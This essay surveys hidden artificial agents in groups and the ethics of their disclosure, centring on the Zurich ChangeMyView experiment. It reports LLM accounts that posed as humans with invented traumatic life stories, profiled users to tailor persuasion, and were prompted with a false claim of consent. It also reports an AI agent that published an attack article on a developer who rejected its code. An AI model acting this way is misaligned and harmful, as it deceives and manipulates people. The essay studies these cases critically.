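# Hidden artificial agents in groups: influence, detection and disclosure

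## What it means for an agent to be hidden in a group

A hidden agent is an artificial agent that takes part in a group whose members do not know it is artificial. It may be a robot among insects, a programmed player in a network game, or a forum account whose posts come from a language model. Scientists use hidden agents to study how groups reach decisions. People also use them on social media to make a product or political cause look popular.

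In *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices* (2007), Halloy, Sempo and colleagues wrapped small robots in paper that carried cockroach scent and placed them in an arena with cockroaches. The cockroaches took the robots for other cockroaches, and both chose between the same two shelters.

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) assigned people to three-person teams that worked on a task by text chat. In some teams, a language model played one or two of the members. The participants knew they were in a study but did not know that a teammate might be software.

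From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and ask others to argue against it. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary the researchers wrote before making the experiment public, describes their decision to tell the community only after the experiment ended.

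In each case, a person or organisation, called the operator, deployed the agents and decided what they were for. An operator steers a group by using agents that act as members to change what the whole group does or believes. A mixed group contains both artificial agents and living animals or humans.

### Four things an operator can conceal

An operator can conceal that any agent is present, that a particular participant is artificial, who the operator is, and what the agent aims to do. On ChangeMyView, the researchers concealed all four. The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments, so members had some reason to think there were none. Some accounts also claimed invented life stories, including that of a counsellor specialising in abuse, according to the Retraction Watch news report *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Inventing a life story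 is lying, which goes further than letting readers assume that a nameless account is human.

The team exercise run by Yan and colleagues hid less, because participants had signed up for a research study and knew that researchers were running it. They did not know that any teammate could be artificial, or that the researchers had instructed each AI teammate to be either supportive or contrarian. Human and AI teammates both appeared in the chat under the names Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

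People can know that a group contains artificial agents without knowing which members they are. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) tried out a chat game called DoppelBot with middle-school students. Three to five students chat under code names with an equal number of AI impostors, each imitating one of the students, and try to vote the impostors out. The students know from the start that half the participants are artificial and what the impostors are trying to do, but they don't know which participants are impostors. Similarly, if a forum announced only that some of its accounts were automated, members would still have to guess which ones.

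Conversely, an account can be open about being an AI agent and still reveal very little about who is responsible for it or what they want. In February 2026, an account that openly identified itself as an AI agent offered code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs. After a developer rejected the code, the account published an article attacking him. Nobody knew whose agent it was. The operator later came forward anonymously and said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the developer estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a human pretending to be one.

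Operators are hard to trace partly because many agents run on a model that belongs to another company, the vendor. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), people on the receiving end see what an agent does but can't see which vendor account is behind it. The vendor sees only the requests that reach its model, not what the agent does elsewhere. The matplotlib agent's operator made tracing harder still by switching between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Anonymity need not be sinister, though. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) suggests that in some settings an agent should be able to show that somebody has authorised it without naming that person.

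An agent can hide that it is artificial without having a harmful aim. In *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017) reviewed 103 papers on automated social media accounts and sorted the accounts by two independent criteria, whether they imitate humans and whether their purpose is malicious, benign or neutral. Spam accounts that post nearly identical messages are malicious and plainly automated. Joke-writing accounts on Twitter post lines that a person might have written, often under a profile that identifies them as bots.

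Labels can also be partial. In the experiments reported in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), the same discussion software joined small groups as "Alex (Moderator)", "Alex (AI Moderator)" or "Alex (AI Participant)". The first label gave Alex's role but omitted that Alex was an AI.

Most of these distinctions do not apply to the cockroaches. An insect presumably has no notion of a machine, an operator or a purpose, so there is little to hide from it except a wrong smell or a wrong way of moving. Animal experiments can therefore show how a hidden member steers a group, but they are much less useful for judging whether hiding wrongs anybody.

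### Social bots and LLM agents

Much of the older literature on hidden accounts is about social bots, which are software-run social media accounts that behave like users. Some researchers count any automated account, as Stieglitz and colleagues found, while others count only accounts that pass for human. One definition in *Social Bots* (2017) adds that the software tries to imitate people and possibly to alter their behaviour. Whether an account is artificial can be a matter of degree. *Social Bots* also counts accounts that a person partly steers, which is relevant to the ChangeMyView experiment, where language models wrote the comments but a researcher checked each one for harmful content.

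An LLM agent is an agent whose words and actions come from a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, describe such agents as moving from tools to participants. To take part in a conversation, the model needs additional software. In DoppelBot, every new message in the chat triggers a decision about whether the impostor should speak; an accusation, for instance, usually calls for a reply. If the impostor should speak, the model drafts an answer that fits the student it is imitating, then rewrites it in that student's style, using the student's earlier messages as a guide. A simple social bot of the 2010s, by contrast, might have posted the same stock reply whenever a keyword came up.

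### Persuading a person and steering a group

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) point out in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that much research on people and machines looks at one person dealing with one system. It is fairly clear that such research should measure whether the person thinks or acts differently afterwards. In a group, members also influence one another, so an agent's effect on the whole group can be much larger or much smaller than its effect on anyone it talks to.

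According to *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), people copy each other because they use what others do as information when they are unsure, and because they want to fit in. A threshold model, in which each person acts once enough others have acted, shows the effect copying can have. Suppose ten people might adopt a new habit. The first will adopt it after seeing one other adopter, the second after seeing two, and so on up to ten. Left alone, nobody starts. If one agent that already has the habit joins them, its example is enough to move only the first person, but that makes two adopters, which is enough to move the second, and so on until all ten have changed.

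If the most easily moved person needs to see two adopters instead of one, the same agent persuades nobody, while two agents lead the whole group to adopt. Yet the ten people are almost exactly as persuadable as before. This is the sort of case Tsvetkova and colleagues have in mind when they argue that nobody can deduce collective outcomes from individual behaviour alone.

The process is positive feedback, in which each member that makes a choice makes the same choice more likely for the others. Cockroaches do this without reasoning. An insect wanders at random until it finds a shelter, and it stays longer when more cockroaches are resting there. The longer each one stays, the fuller the shelter gets. The group needs no leader, and no insect has to compare the shelters. Halloy and colleagues programmed their robots with the same rule, so robots and cockroaches could each keep the other in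 a shelter longer.

People also infer what is normal from what others do. Someone who sees many members of a forum voice an opinion tends to conclude that it is common there and safe to express. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that citizens update their opinions based more on their peers' norms than on evidence, which gives operators a reason to fake agreement. They use the term "synthetic consensus" for what looks like agreement among many independent people but was produced by one operator.

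The damage comes from the false appearance of independence. Suppose a reader doubles her odds that a claim is true each time someone independently endorses it. Five endorsements multiply her odds by 32. If one operator is behind all five, they should count as at most one endorsement and no more than double her odds, but she can't correct for this unless she knows about the operator. The five messages can mislead her even if none of them is false or very persuasive.

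An agent can also influence people it never addressed. Chen and colleagues study how groups settle on shared conventions, using a game that pairs members at random for 40 rounds. In each round, both partners describe the same abstract shape and then see each other's description. Nobody supplies a vocabulary, so shared descriptions have to develop through many small adjustments between pairs. A phrase that an agent uses in an early round can pass through two or three people and much later reach someone who has never been paired with the agent and hears it from a human.

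Reading messages one at a time may reveal nothing odd. According to *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), each message can look organic while the coordinated influence appears only in how opinion shifts across the group.

Whether the members know about an agent also matters. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that covert agents can change a group's outcome even if the humans behave as they always do, because the machines act differently from people. Once members know or suspect that machines are present, they may treat both the machines and one another differently. Telling a group about an agent is therefore an intervention in itself, apart from the question of whether members have a right to know.

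### Consent beforehand, debriefing afterwards

Research ethics has long dealt with concealment through informed consent and debriefing. Informed consent is a person's agreement to take part in research after being told what it involves. Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers concealed and why.

Yan and colleagues used both consent and debriefing. Their participants' consent was incomplete, because the researchers presented the study as an online collaboration activity. At the end, the researchers told them that the study had used AI teammates and explained why they had been deceived. Nobody consented to the experiment on ChangeMyView. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and that the moderators told the members on 26 April.

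Both tools suit a study with a list of participants, such as a private chat among three people. A public forum also has readers who never post but who talk to other people. If influence spreads second-hand, it will reach some people whom researchers could not have asked beforehand and cannot find afterwards. Many operators are not doing research at all. For them, the relevant idea is disclosure, which is broader. It means telling those affected that a participant is artificial and, in stricter versions, who operates it and why.

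### Three questions and three views

When, if ever, is it acceptable to use hidden agents to steer a group? Can anyone detect these agents? What should their operators have to disclose? These questions depend on each other, since a duty to disclose has little force if nobody can find the operators who ignore it.

There are three competing views on when hidden participation is acceptable. The first is that operators must always tell the members. A ChangeMyView moderator took a similar position, telling Retraction Watch that manipulating members without asking was "a line we cannot accept being crossed". The second is that concealment is sometimes justified. The Zurich researchers argued this when they defended their study as too important to forgo and impossible to carry out openly. The third is that rules should target conduct and coordination, above all one operator posing as many independent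 people. Schroeder and colleagues lean toward this view, asking platforms to look for coordinated accounts instead of judging the content of posts.

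## The view that group members must always be told

Calls for a general duty to disclose predate today's language models. In 1865 the British parliament required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. In *Turing's Red Flag*, the computer scientist Walsh (2015) used that law as the model for a "Turing Red Flag law" for machines. He thought the 1865 law was too restrictive, but agreed that the public has a right to a warning while it is still getting used to a new technology. Under his proposal, designers would have to build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and each system would have to identify itself at the start of any interaction. The duty would also apply between machines. For example, someone who uses a bot to negotiate the price of a car would want the bot to be told whether it was dealing with a salesperson or another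 bot.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a harsher proposal in a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*. He called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and wanted the law to forbid making them or passing them along. Daily Nous reported in *Dennett on AI* that he thought they could destroy "not just economies but human freedom itself".

The comparison with forged money explains part of this. A forged note cheats the shopkeeper who accepts it and gives every shopkeeper a reason to check every note, which inconveniences honest customers. Similarly, people who know that some accounts are counterfeit have reason to doubt the real ones. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which people who believed that another member of an online community was using AI thought worse of that member and trusted them less. Philosophical Disquisitions, a philosophy blog,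 warns against resting Dennett's whole case on the analogy with money. The analogy explains the damage to trust, but the claim about freedom depends on how hidden speakers can affect people's decisions.

In *The New Laws of Robotics*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposes two separate rules on disclosure. He says that AI should not "counterfeit humanity" and that an AI system must always indicate who created, controls and owns it. The matplotlib agent followed the first rule but not the second.

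The ChangeMyView moderators based their objection on what their members had chosen. In their statement, which the AI Incident Database reprints as *META* (2025), they call the forum "a decidedly human space that rejects undisclosed AI as a core value". They would have refused permission if the researchers had asked, and they considered even a well-designed study of this kind unethical.

The case for always telling members rests on three separate arguments, and they do not all rule out the same things.

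### Trust depends on who is speaking

People can't check most of what they hear, so they decide how far to trust it partly by who is speaking. When someone on a forum describes ten years of caring for a parent with dementia, readers give her comment weight because she has done it. If they knew software had written the comment, they might give it less weight or skip it. An operator who conceals this takes away a decision that was theirs to make, even if they would have found the comment just as convincing. Readers are also unlikely to protect themselves by asking, because, as *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI systems that imitate particular people, points out, people in everyday conversation assume that others are who they claim to be.

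The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, follows this reasoning. Its policy requires writers to disclose their use of language models and lets readers decide whether to read on. The policy was meant partly to save readers' time, since some AI-written posts look worthwhile but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

People who join an anonymous forum such as ChangeMyView know that names are missing and can allow for it, but they still assume that each account belongs to a person who has lived some life and can only write so much in a day. They rely on that assumption when they read a personal story or count how many people disagree with them. This is the reply to the objection that members who already accept unknown speakers, any of whom could be a liar or a lobbyist, seem to lose nothing if one more is an artificial agent. Disclosure also doesn't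 require names. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes tools that would let people prove to a website that they are real without revealing who they are.

One could also object that an argument is as good as its reasoning, whoever wrote it. This is true of proofs and much of what people post on ChangeMyView, but not of testimony, where the evidence is that something happened to the speaker. One of the Zurich accounts claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape. His story gives readers no evidence once they learn that he doesn't exist.

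Many hidden agents harm nobody, so a duty to announce all of them can seem fussy. Google's phone assistant Duplex called hotels to confirm reservations without telling the staff they were talking to a computer. The staff had little to lose, yet Pasquale told The Jakarta Post, in *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI* (2019), that there was an immediate backlash because people thought Google was trying to pass its machines off as human. Supporters of disclosure can say that the operator shouldn't be the one to judge what is harmless, and that a one-sentence announcement would barely interfere with a harmless bot's work.

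That reply works for Duplex, but less well where the announcement would spoil the purpose, as it might in a role-play. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower duty, under which an AI system must plainly state what it is when someone directly asks. It may answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?", because it can perform that role, but never to "Are you a human?". Users can then stay immersed in a story and still check whenever they want.

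This narrower rule protects people less well in groups. Someone reading a thread with forty accounts is unlikely to question each one, and people who only read don't question any. The case for an announcement at the start, as Walsh wanted, is therefore stronger in a group than in a private conversation.

Some people write with AI because they have a disability or are working in a foreign language. A person with dyslexia may have a model tidy her rough notes. A strict duty to disclose could push her into revealing the disability, and studies that Lloyd and colleagues cite suggest readers would trust her less for using AI. Communities have very different rules on AI writing. Rules text from a discussion of AI policy at the SCP Foundation Wiki, a collaborative fiction site, bans using generative models to "generate, translate, or edit" what readers see, with a permanent ban as the penalty. LessWrong,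 a forum for essays on reasoning and AI, lets established users write with AI help if they add significant value and vouch for everything in the result.

A defender of disclosure can use LessWrong's test. Members need to know who is taking part, and a woman who uses a model to fix her grammar is still the participant, because she chose what to say and will answer for it. Walsh's law, similarly, would cover only systems with some freedom to act on their own. The distinction can be unclear, however. The Zurich researchers reviewed every comment, so they might say that they too were people writing with AI help. But they were checking for harm, not vouching for what the comments said, and nobody could have vouched for the life stories because they were invented.

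On this first argument, a false identity is the worst kind of concealment because it gives readers a specific but false reason to trust the participant. Hiding that a participant is artificial is also wrong whenever readers would care about it. Hiding a participant's purpose matters too, but it is no worse for software than for a person whom a company secretly pays to praise its product.

### Influence that works by staying hidden

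Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, explain why an operator's good aim, such as getting people to eat better, would not settle whether hidden influence is acceptable. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, happen in the open. A persuader offers reasons that the other person can weigh, while a coercer leaves her only one reasonable option, and she knows it.

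Openness matters because people can allow for an influence they know about. A shopper who knows that the salesman earns a commission can discount his enthusiasm. If she can't see the influence, she may end up pursuing a goal she didn't choose, or acting for reasons that are not her own. This damages the way she decides, so a good outcome does not undo it. Susser and colleagues imagine a well-meaning manipulator who subtly gets a man to eat better, exercise and work hard. The man is healthier and perhaps richer, but he no longer understands why he acts as he does.

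One of the weaknesses they mention is the bandwagon effect, people's tendency to go along with what others have decided. A hidden member of a group is well placed to exploit it. For example, a health charity that wants a neighbourhood forum to support a vaccination drive might add a few accounts whose supposed owners say they have already signed up. Even if the drive is excellent, residents who follow would think they were joining their neighbours, and they could not discover otherwise by reflecting on their own motives.

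In *(Online) manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2021) denies that manipulation has to be hidden. He borrows the case of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. The father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Even if she sees exactly what he is doing, it still looks like manipulation. Hidden influence can also be innocent, as when a patient doesn't notice what a nurse does during an operation. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to stay hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the target saw through it. Whether someone was manipulated would then depend on how alert they were, and policymakers might try to educate victims when they ought to restrain manipulators.

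In Klenk's view, a manipulator chooses a way of getting someone to do something without caring whether it shows that person any reasons for doing it. Klenk first called this carelessness, but later called it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggested laziness and manipulators often plan with great care.

If Klenk is right, an agent that plays on people's guilt is manipulating them even if it is labelled as artificial. A hidden agent might also avoid manipulation if its operator cared about giving people sound reasons and chose its methods accordingly. Supporters of disclosure can accept both points, because they need to show only that concealment takes away a defence people would otherwise have. Susser and colleagues themselves think a bare notice is too little, since people would have to know who is trying to manipulate them, how and why in order to resist.

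Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so the claim that manipulative technology reduces anyone's autonomy needs evidence. This is a fair challenge to sweeping claims such as Dennett's about human freedom. It does less to excuse the health charity, because the residents have a complaint about one decision even if they make all their others as freely as before.

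Taken strictly, the argument from manipulation applies to hidden purposes and methods, not to hidden presence alone. Duplex, for example, exploited nobody's weakness by confirming a booking. The argument does cover a false identity that an operator uses to sway someone, because Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. By this argument, Walsh's law would not go far enough, because an agent could announce that it was artificial without disclosing its purpose.

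### A group's right to set its own membership

The moderators' complaint rests on the idea that a group may decide who can join and on what terms, so it does not depend on any member being worse off. ChangeMyView's rules exclude undisclosed AI, and Reddit requires users to follow the rules of each forum they take part in. An operator who gets an agent in by concealment overrides the group's decision, whatever the agent does there. Because that decision belonged to the members together, permission from a few of them would not be enough. If the researchers had privately obtained consent from every person their accounts replied to, the forum would still have contained agents that its rules excluded.

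Online poker, one of Walsh's examples, helps separate this wrong from harm. Most poker sites ban bots. If somebody enters a bot that steadily loses money, the other players profit, but they do not get the game against people that they agreed to.

The moderators wrote that "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals." The Zurich researchers replied that the bot had done "little harm", and the university called the risks minimal, but neither answer addresses the effect on the community. Jaidka and Ahmed likewise suggest that research ethics, with its emphasis on individual consent, may overlook a community's norms. They recommend that future guidelines consider consulting communities and prohibiting identity impersonation in places meant for deliberation. The university's ethics commission told the moderators that it would scrutinise such studies more strictly in future,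 including by coordinating with communities beforehand.

The moderators of a forum like this have more authority to speak for the group than an outside operator, who has none. Their authority may be weak, since they are a few volunteers and many members may never have read the rules, let alone voted on them. But the rules were public, and members who disliked them could object or leave.

A bigger difficulty is that most groups have no such rule. Lloyd and colleagues compared the rules of 227,737 English-language Reddit communities in July 2023 and November 2024. Only 1.2% had a rule about AI at the later date, more than double the earlier share. Among the largest 1% of communities in their 2024 sample, 17% had one. Such rules were less common in communities devoted to social support, where an AI agent posing as a fellow sufferer might do particular harm. Supporters of universal disclosure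 can answer that the lack of a rule does not mean hidden agents are welcome, because communities that developed when nearly all their members were human had little reason to write one. That seems right, but it repeats the first argument, about what people assume when they talk to strangers.

A group's right to set its terms also includes the right to choose concealment. The students who play DoppelBot agree to play without knowing which players are artificial, so keeping this from them doesn't override their choice. Under this third argument, then, what an operator may do depends on the group's rules. On ChangeMyView, an operator may not hide an agent, however good the purpose. In a community that bans AI altogether, even an openly labelled agent would break the rules. If the rules don't cover an operator's purpose, the argument gives no separate reason to reveal it.

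### Exceptions to the duty

Few supporters of disclosure would require it without exception. Walsh admits that a machine posing as human might make interactive fiction more engaging and, more controversially, be a better companion for elderly people. He thinks readers may not mind unlabelled stock tables or weather maps, and allows that society might repeal his law once autonomous systems are ordinary. *Who are you?* would allow undisclosed impersonation in narrow, low-stakes cases. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulating someone could be justified if it were the only way to save a life, though they expect such cases to be rare.

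If the rule allows exceptions, a researcher can argue that an important study should be one, so it matters a lot who can grant them. A legislature can debate an exception before anybody relies on it, and a group can decide on one for itself. The Zurich researchers had approval from their university's ethics commission, but nobody asked the forum for permission.

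## The view that concealment is sometimes justified

Research ethics has long had rules for exceptions of this kind, because researchers cannot study some behaviour openly. An employer who knows that someone is testing her for racial bias will probably treat every applicant well, so researchers send her applications from made-up people to find out how she normally behaves. *Informed consent*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, rejects the simple rule "informed consent for everything" and notes that dozens of ethics boards and a US appeals court have accepted field experiments on discrimination that use deception without consent.

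The same reasoning can support hidden agents. To learn how people respond to software they believe is human, an experimenter has to let them believe it. Companies and propagandists can run such tests and keep the results secret. If researchers never run them, the public may learn how well hidden agents work only after someone has used them to do harm.

### The conditions for deceiving research participants

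In the United States, a federal regulation known as the Common Rule covers research on people that federal agencies fund or conduct. Institutional review boards, committees that check the ethics of proposed studies, apply it. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a board may waive informed consent only if it finds that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk to the participants;
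- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- if they use information that identifies people, they could not practicably do the research with that information in anonymous form;
- the waiver will not harm the participants' rights or welfare; and
- the participants will learn more afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

A board must find the same things before it lets researchers tell participants only part of the truth.

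The American Psychological Association's ethics code also considers the value of the research, which this list leaves out. Under the code, psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's likely scientific, educational or applied value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. They may never deceive people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

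Neither set of rules binds a Swiss university, but Swiss ethicists use similar ones. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, lists her conditions for a study without prior consent. It should carry only the kind of risk people face in daily life, no other scientific method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be valuable enough to justify the missing consent. Afterwards, researchers should explain what they did and let people opt out. Hurst adds that research in a community needs the consent of whoever is in charge there. That rule was originally for rural communities, but it also applies in schools, where researchers ask the administration first. She thinks the Zurich team should have asked Reddit's moderators in the same way.

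A study has to meet all of these conditions, so under the Common Rule a board can't waive consent for a risky study even if its findings would be unusually valuable. The "could not practicably" condition isn't met just because people would refuse. As a reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report wrote, "they will say no" is never an acceptable reason for failing to ask.

### The Zurich team's defence and the replies

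The Zurich researchers' best argument for concealment was that studies with consent "can't simulate how users behave when unaware of persuasive attempts", as they wrote in comments to the forum quoted in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). Most earlier experiments on AI persuasion used paid volunteers who knew that researchers were watching them. If the Zurich team had announced its experiment, it would have measured how people treat suspected bots instead.

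In a statement reproduced in ZME Science's *University of Zurich researchers secretly deployed AI bots on Reddit*, the team also argued that the answer mattered because anyone could already use the same persuasive tools, including people who want to manipulate elections. They cited their ethics approval and their review of every comment, and noted that their accounts produced only a tiny share of the forum's posts.

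This view is partly persuasive. A person who posts on ChangeMyView has invited strangers to change his mind. If an AI account had given him a good argument and claimed nothing about its life, he would have got roughly what he asked for.

The ethics approval is weaker support for the concealment than it sounds. In *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had found the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. According to the moderators' statement in the AI Incident Database, the researchers also replaced the "values based arguments" the committee had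 authorised with personalised ones, without consulting it again.

The human review did not protect members very well either, since it let through the supposed rape survivor's story. Kevin Munger, a political scientist who has run online field experiments for nearly a decade, examined the team's plan in *do not worry about ethical implications*. The plan allowed a researcher to review a comment shortly after it went up. It also told reviewers to delete any comment that mentioned being AI-generated, so the review helped hide the use of AI. Munger took his title from the prompt for the model that profiled members, in which the team falsely told the model that members had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics.

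The moderators denied that the team needed to experiment on forum members. They pointed out that OpenAI had recently tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of ChangeMyView discussions. *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) explains that recruited testers rated the posts, so no forum member had to argue with a hidden AI.

An archive test of this kind can show whether readers find a model's arguments convincing, but not whether someone gives up an opinion he actually holds because he thinks another person has talked him out of it. Munger thinks we learned very little from the Zurich study, but he says that any difference between its results and OpenAI's would come from the members' belief that they were dealing with real people. So the Zurich researchers were right that they could not answer their whole question with the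 archive, though they could have used it to answer much of the question without deceiving anyone.

Whether the remaining findings justified the deception depends partly on how well the researchers designed the study. Munger complains that they excluded every post that was later deleted by its writer, more than half of the total, which could have made the comments look more persuasive than they were. He also objects that they did not control for truth or effort. A made-up life story can contain whatever suits the argument, and a model will write longer comments than most members have time to write. If the value of the findings is supposed to excuse the deception, these weaknesses are ethical problems as well as scientific ones.

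Other critics focused on the harm. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, wrote on Bluesky that deceiving and manipulating people in online communities without consent is not low-risk. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

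The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) identified two affected groups that a study of individual risk would overlook: the marginalised people whom the accounts impersonated, and researchers, because companies have used past scandals as a reason to restrict public-interest research. The risk to researchers complicates the Zurich team's defence, because a covert study that teaches the public about AI persuasion could also make later studies of it harder.

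The researchers apologised for the disruption and decided not to publish, though their draft had already circulated. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told Ho that the experiment had left him feeling violated, but he also said that the researchers were probably well-meaning and right about the dangers of AI.

### Two studies under the same conditions

The conditions lead to different conclusions about concealment on ChangeMyView and in a laboratory team like those in Yan and colleagues' study. Members of those teams agreed to take part in research but did not know that a teammate might be software.

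The laboratory study easily meets the condition on risk. A teammate who keeps disagreeing during a short task may be irritating, but that kind of irritation is common at work. US guidance that Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College reproduces gives playing an online game as an example of a harmless intervention, and a team task in a chat window is similar.

A study whose accounts only argued might have counted as low-risk, since ChangeMyView members argue with strangers all the time. But Hurst thinks the account that posed as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of that category, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. She admits that she might not have foreseen this on an ethics committee. The researchers had less excuse, since their planned prompt allowed the model to invent personas, as Willison points out in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated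 Comments*.

Telling the laboratory participants which teammate was artificial would have changed the behaviour under study, as would telling individual forum members. But the Zurich team could have asked the moderators privately without alerting anyone else. The moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. They would have refused this study, but asking them was still practicable.

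The condition on identifying information barely affects the laboratory team, whose members need only chat under assigned names. For some of the posts they answered on ChangeMyView, the researchers had a model read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and infer the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. They needed these profiles to test whether tailoring comments to the reader helps, but not to test whether AI comments persuade people.

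As for rights and welfare, the laboratory participants had volunteered and could leave, whereas the forum members had not volunteered and were relying on a rule that banned what the researchers did.

A well-designed version of the ChangeMyView study would be more valuable than a laboratory task, because it would show how people treat opinions they care about in a place where they normally discuss them, while a laboratory task shows how strangers cooperate on something a researcher made up. The Zurich team relied on this advantage when they wrote that the study's benefits "substantially outweigh its risks". But minimal risk is a threshold for a waiver, so a study that exceeds it is ineligible even if its benefits outweigh its risks.

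The two studies differ most clearly in debriefing. Laboratory researchers can explain everything before participants leave. The American Psychological Association's deadline for debriefing is the end of data collection, but ChangeMyView's members heard nothing until weeks after that, even though the researchers could have messaged each person whose post they had answered.

The laboratory study therefore passes. The ChangeMyView study fails on members' rights and on debriefing, and probably on risk. A better version would have obtained the moderators' permission, given the accounts no invented personal histories, and promptly messaged everyone whose post an account had answered. The members still would not have consented beforehand, but a consent waiver exists for that situation.

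Researchers could also ask members for general consent to deception. The Retraction Watch reader, borrowing an idea from the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested asking members whether they would accept some deceptive posts for research, without saying which or when. US rules already allow something similar for harmless behavioural studies, where participants can agree in advance that researchers may mislead them about the study's purpose. Members who had agreed might be on their guard for a while, so the results would not match those from people who suspected nothing. But over several months most would probably go back to arguing as usual.

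### Do people object to the deception or to the experiment?

Companies and political campaigns try out ways of influencing people every day, usually without asking them and often without measuring the results properly. The bioethics researcher Michelle Meyer argues that people object less to such practices than to the experiments that would test them. If she is right, some of the anger at covert research may be a poor guide to whether the research is wrong.

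Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* describes 16 studies in which a total of 5,873 participants read short stories about a leader's decision. In one story, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a list of safety precautions. He prints the list on every doctor's badge in one version, hangs it up as a poster in another, and in a third tries both on different patients to see which works better. Each participant read one version and rated how appropriate the decision was. *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections* (Bownds, 2019) quotes the researchers' summary that people often approve of giving everyone either untested policy but disapprove of comparing the two.

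Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that the result could come from the way Meyer's team had analysed the ratings. Suppose half of the participants rate badges 5 and posters 1, and the other half do the reverse. Both policies then average 3, although everybody dislikes one of them. The experiment includes both, so if people judge it by the part they like least, it averages 1, even though nobody objects to experiments as such. When the critics corrected for this, the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested, out of nine in the original paper.

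Meyer and her co-authors answered in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), this time asking each participant to judge both policies and the experiment. Many participants approved of both policies but objected to the experiment comparing them. The aversion therefore seems to be real, at least for some people and some experiments.

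Meyer's argument doesn't help the Zurich team much, because it applies to practices that people would accept without the experiment. If a forum already had an openly labelled AI moderator, its members would have little reason to object to a test comparing two politely worded reminders. But ChangeMyView members had not accepted undisclosed AI accounts, whether or not they were part of a study.

Munger argues that a field experiment is ethical if its treatment is, because the control group usually gets nothing and collecting the data raises the same issues as any observational study. He thinks it is good to try to reduce racist harassment but wrong to fill a good-faith debating forum with made-up stories.

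### Hidden agents outside research

Munger had himself used false identities in a study published in 2017. He ran Twitter accounts that replied to white men who had used a racist slur against other users, reminding them that their words hurt real people. Some of the accounts appeared to belong to a white man and others to a black man, and some had many more followers than others. Harassers who received a reply from an apparently white man with many followers used the slur significantly less afterwards.

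The accounts probably would not have worked as well if they had been labelled as artificial, since the effect depended on who seemed to be speaking. They gave the harassers a false reason to listen, which is wrong according to the argument from trust. But the message was true and took seconds to read, and the accounts asked each man only to stop abusing strangers. The disguise seems to be the only thing he could complain about, and a defender of concealment can reasonably say that this complaint counts for less than the interests of the people he was abusing.

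The problem with this view is that the operator decides which aims are good enough. Munger himself says the Zurich researchers would probably agree with his rule. In research, a committee can at least disagree with the operator, even if its advice isn't always binding. A charity or company that puts a hidden agent into a forum usually has nobody in that role.

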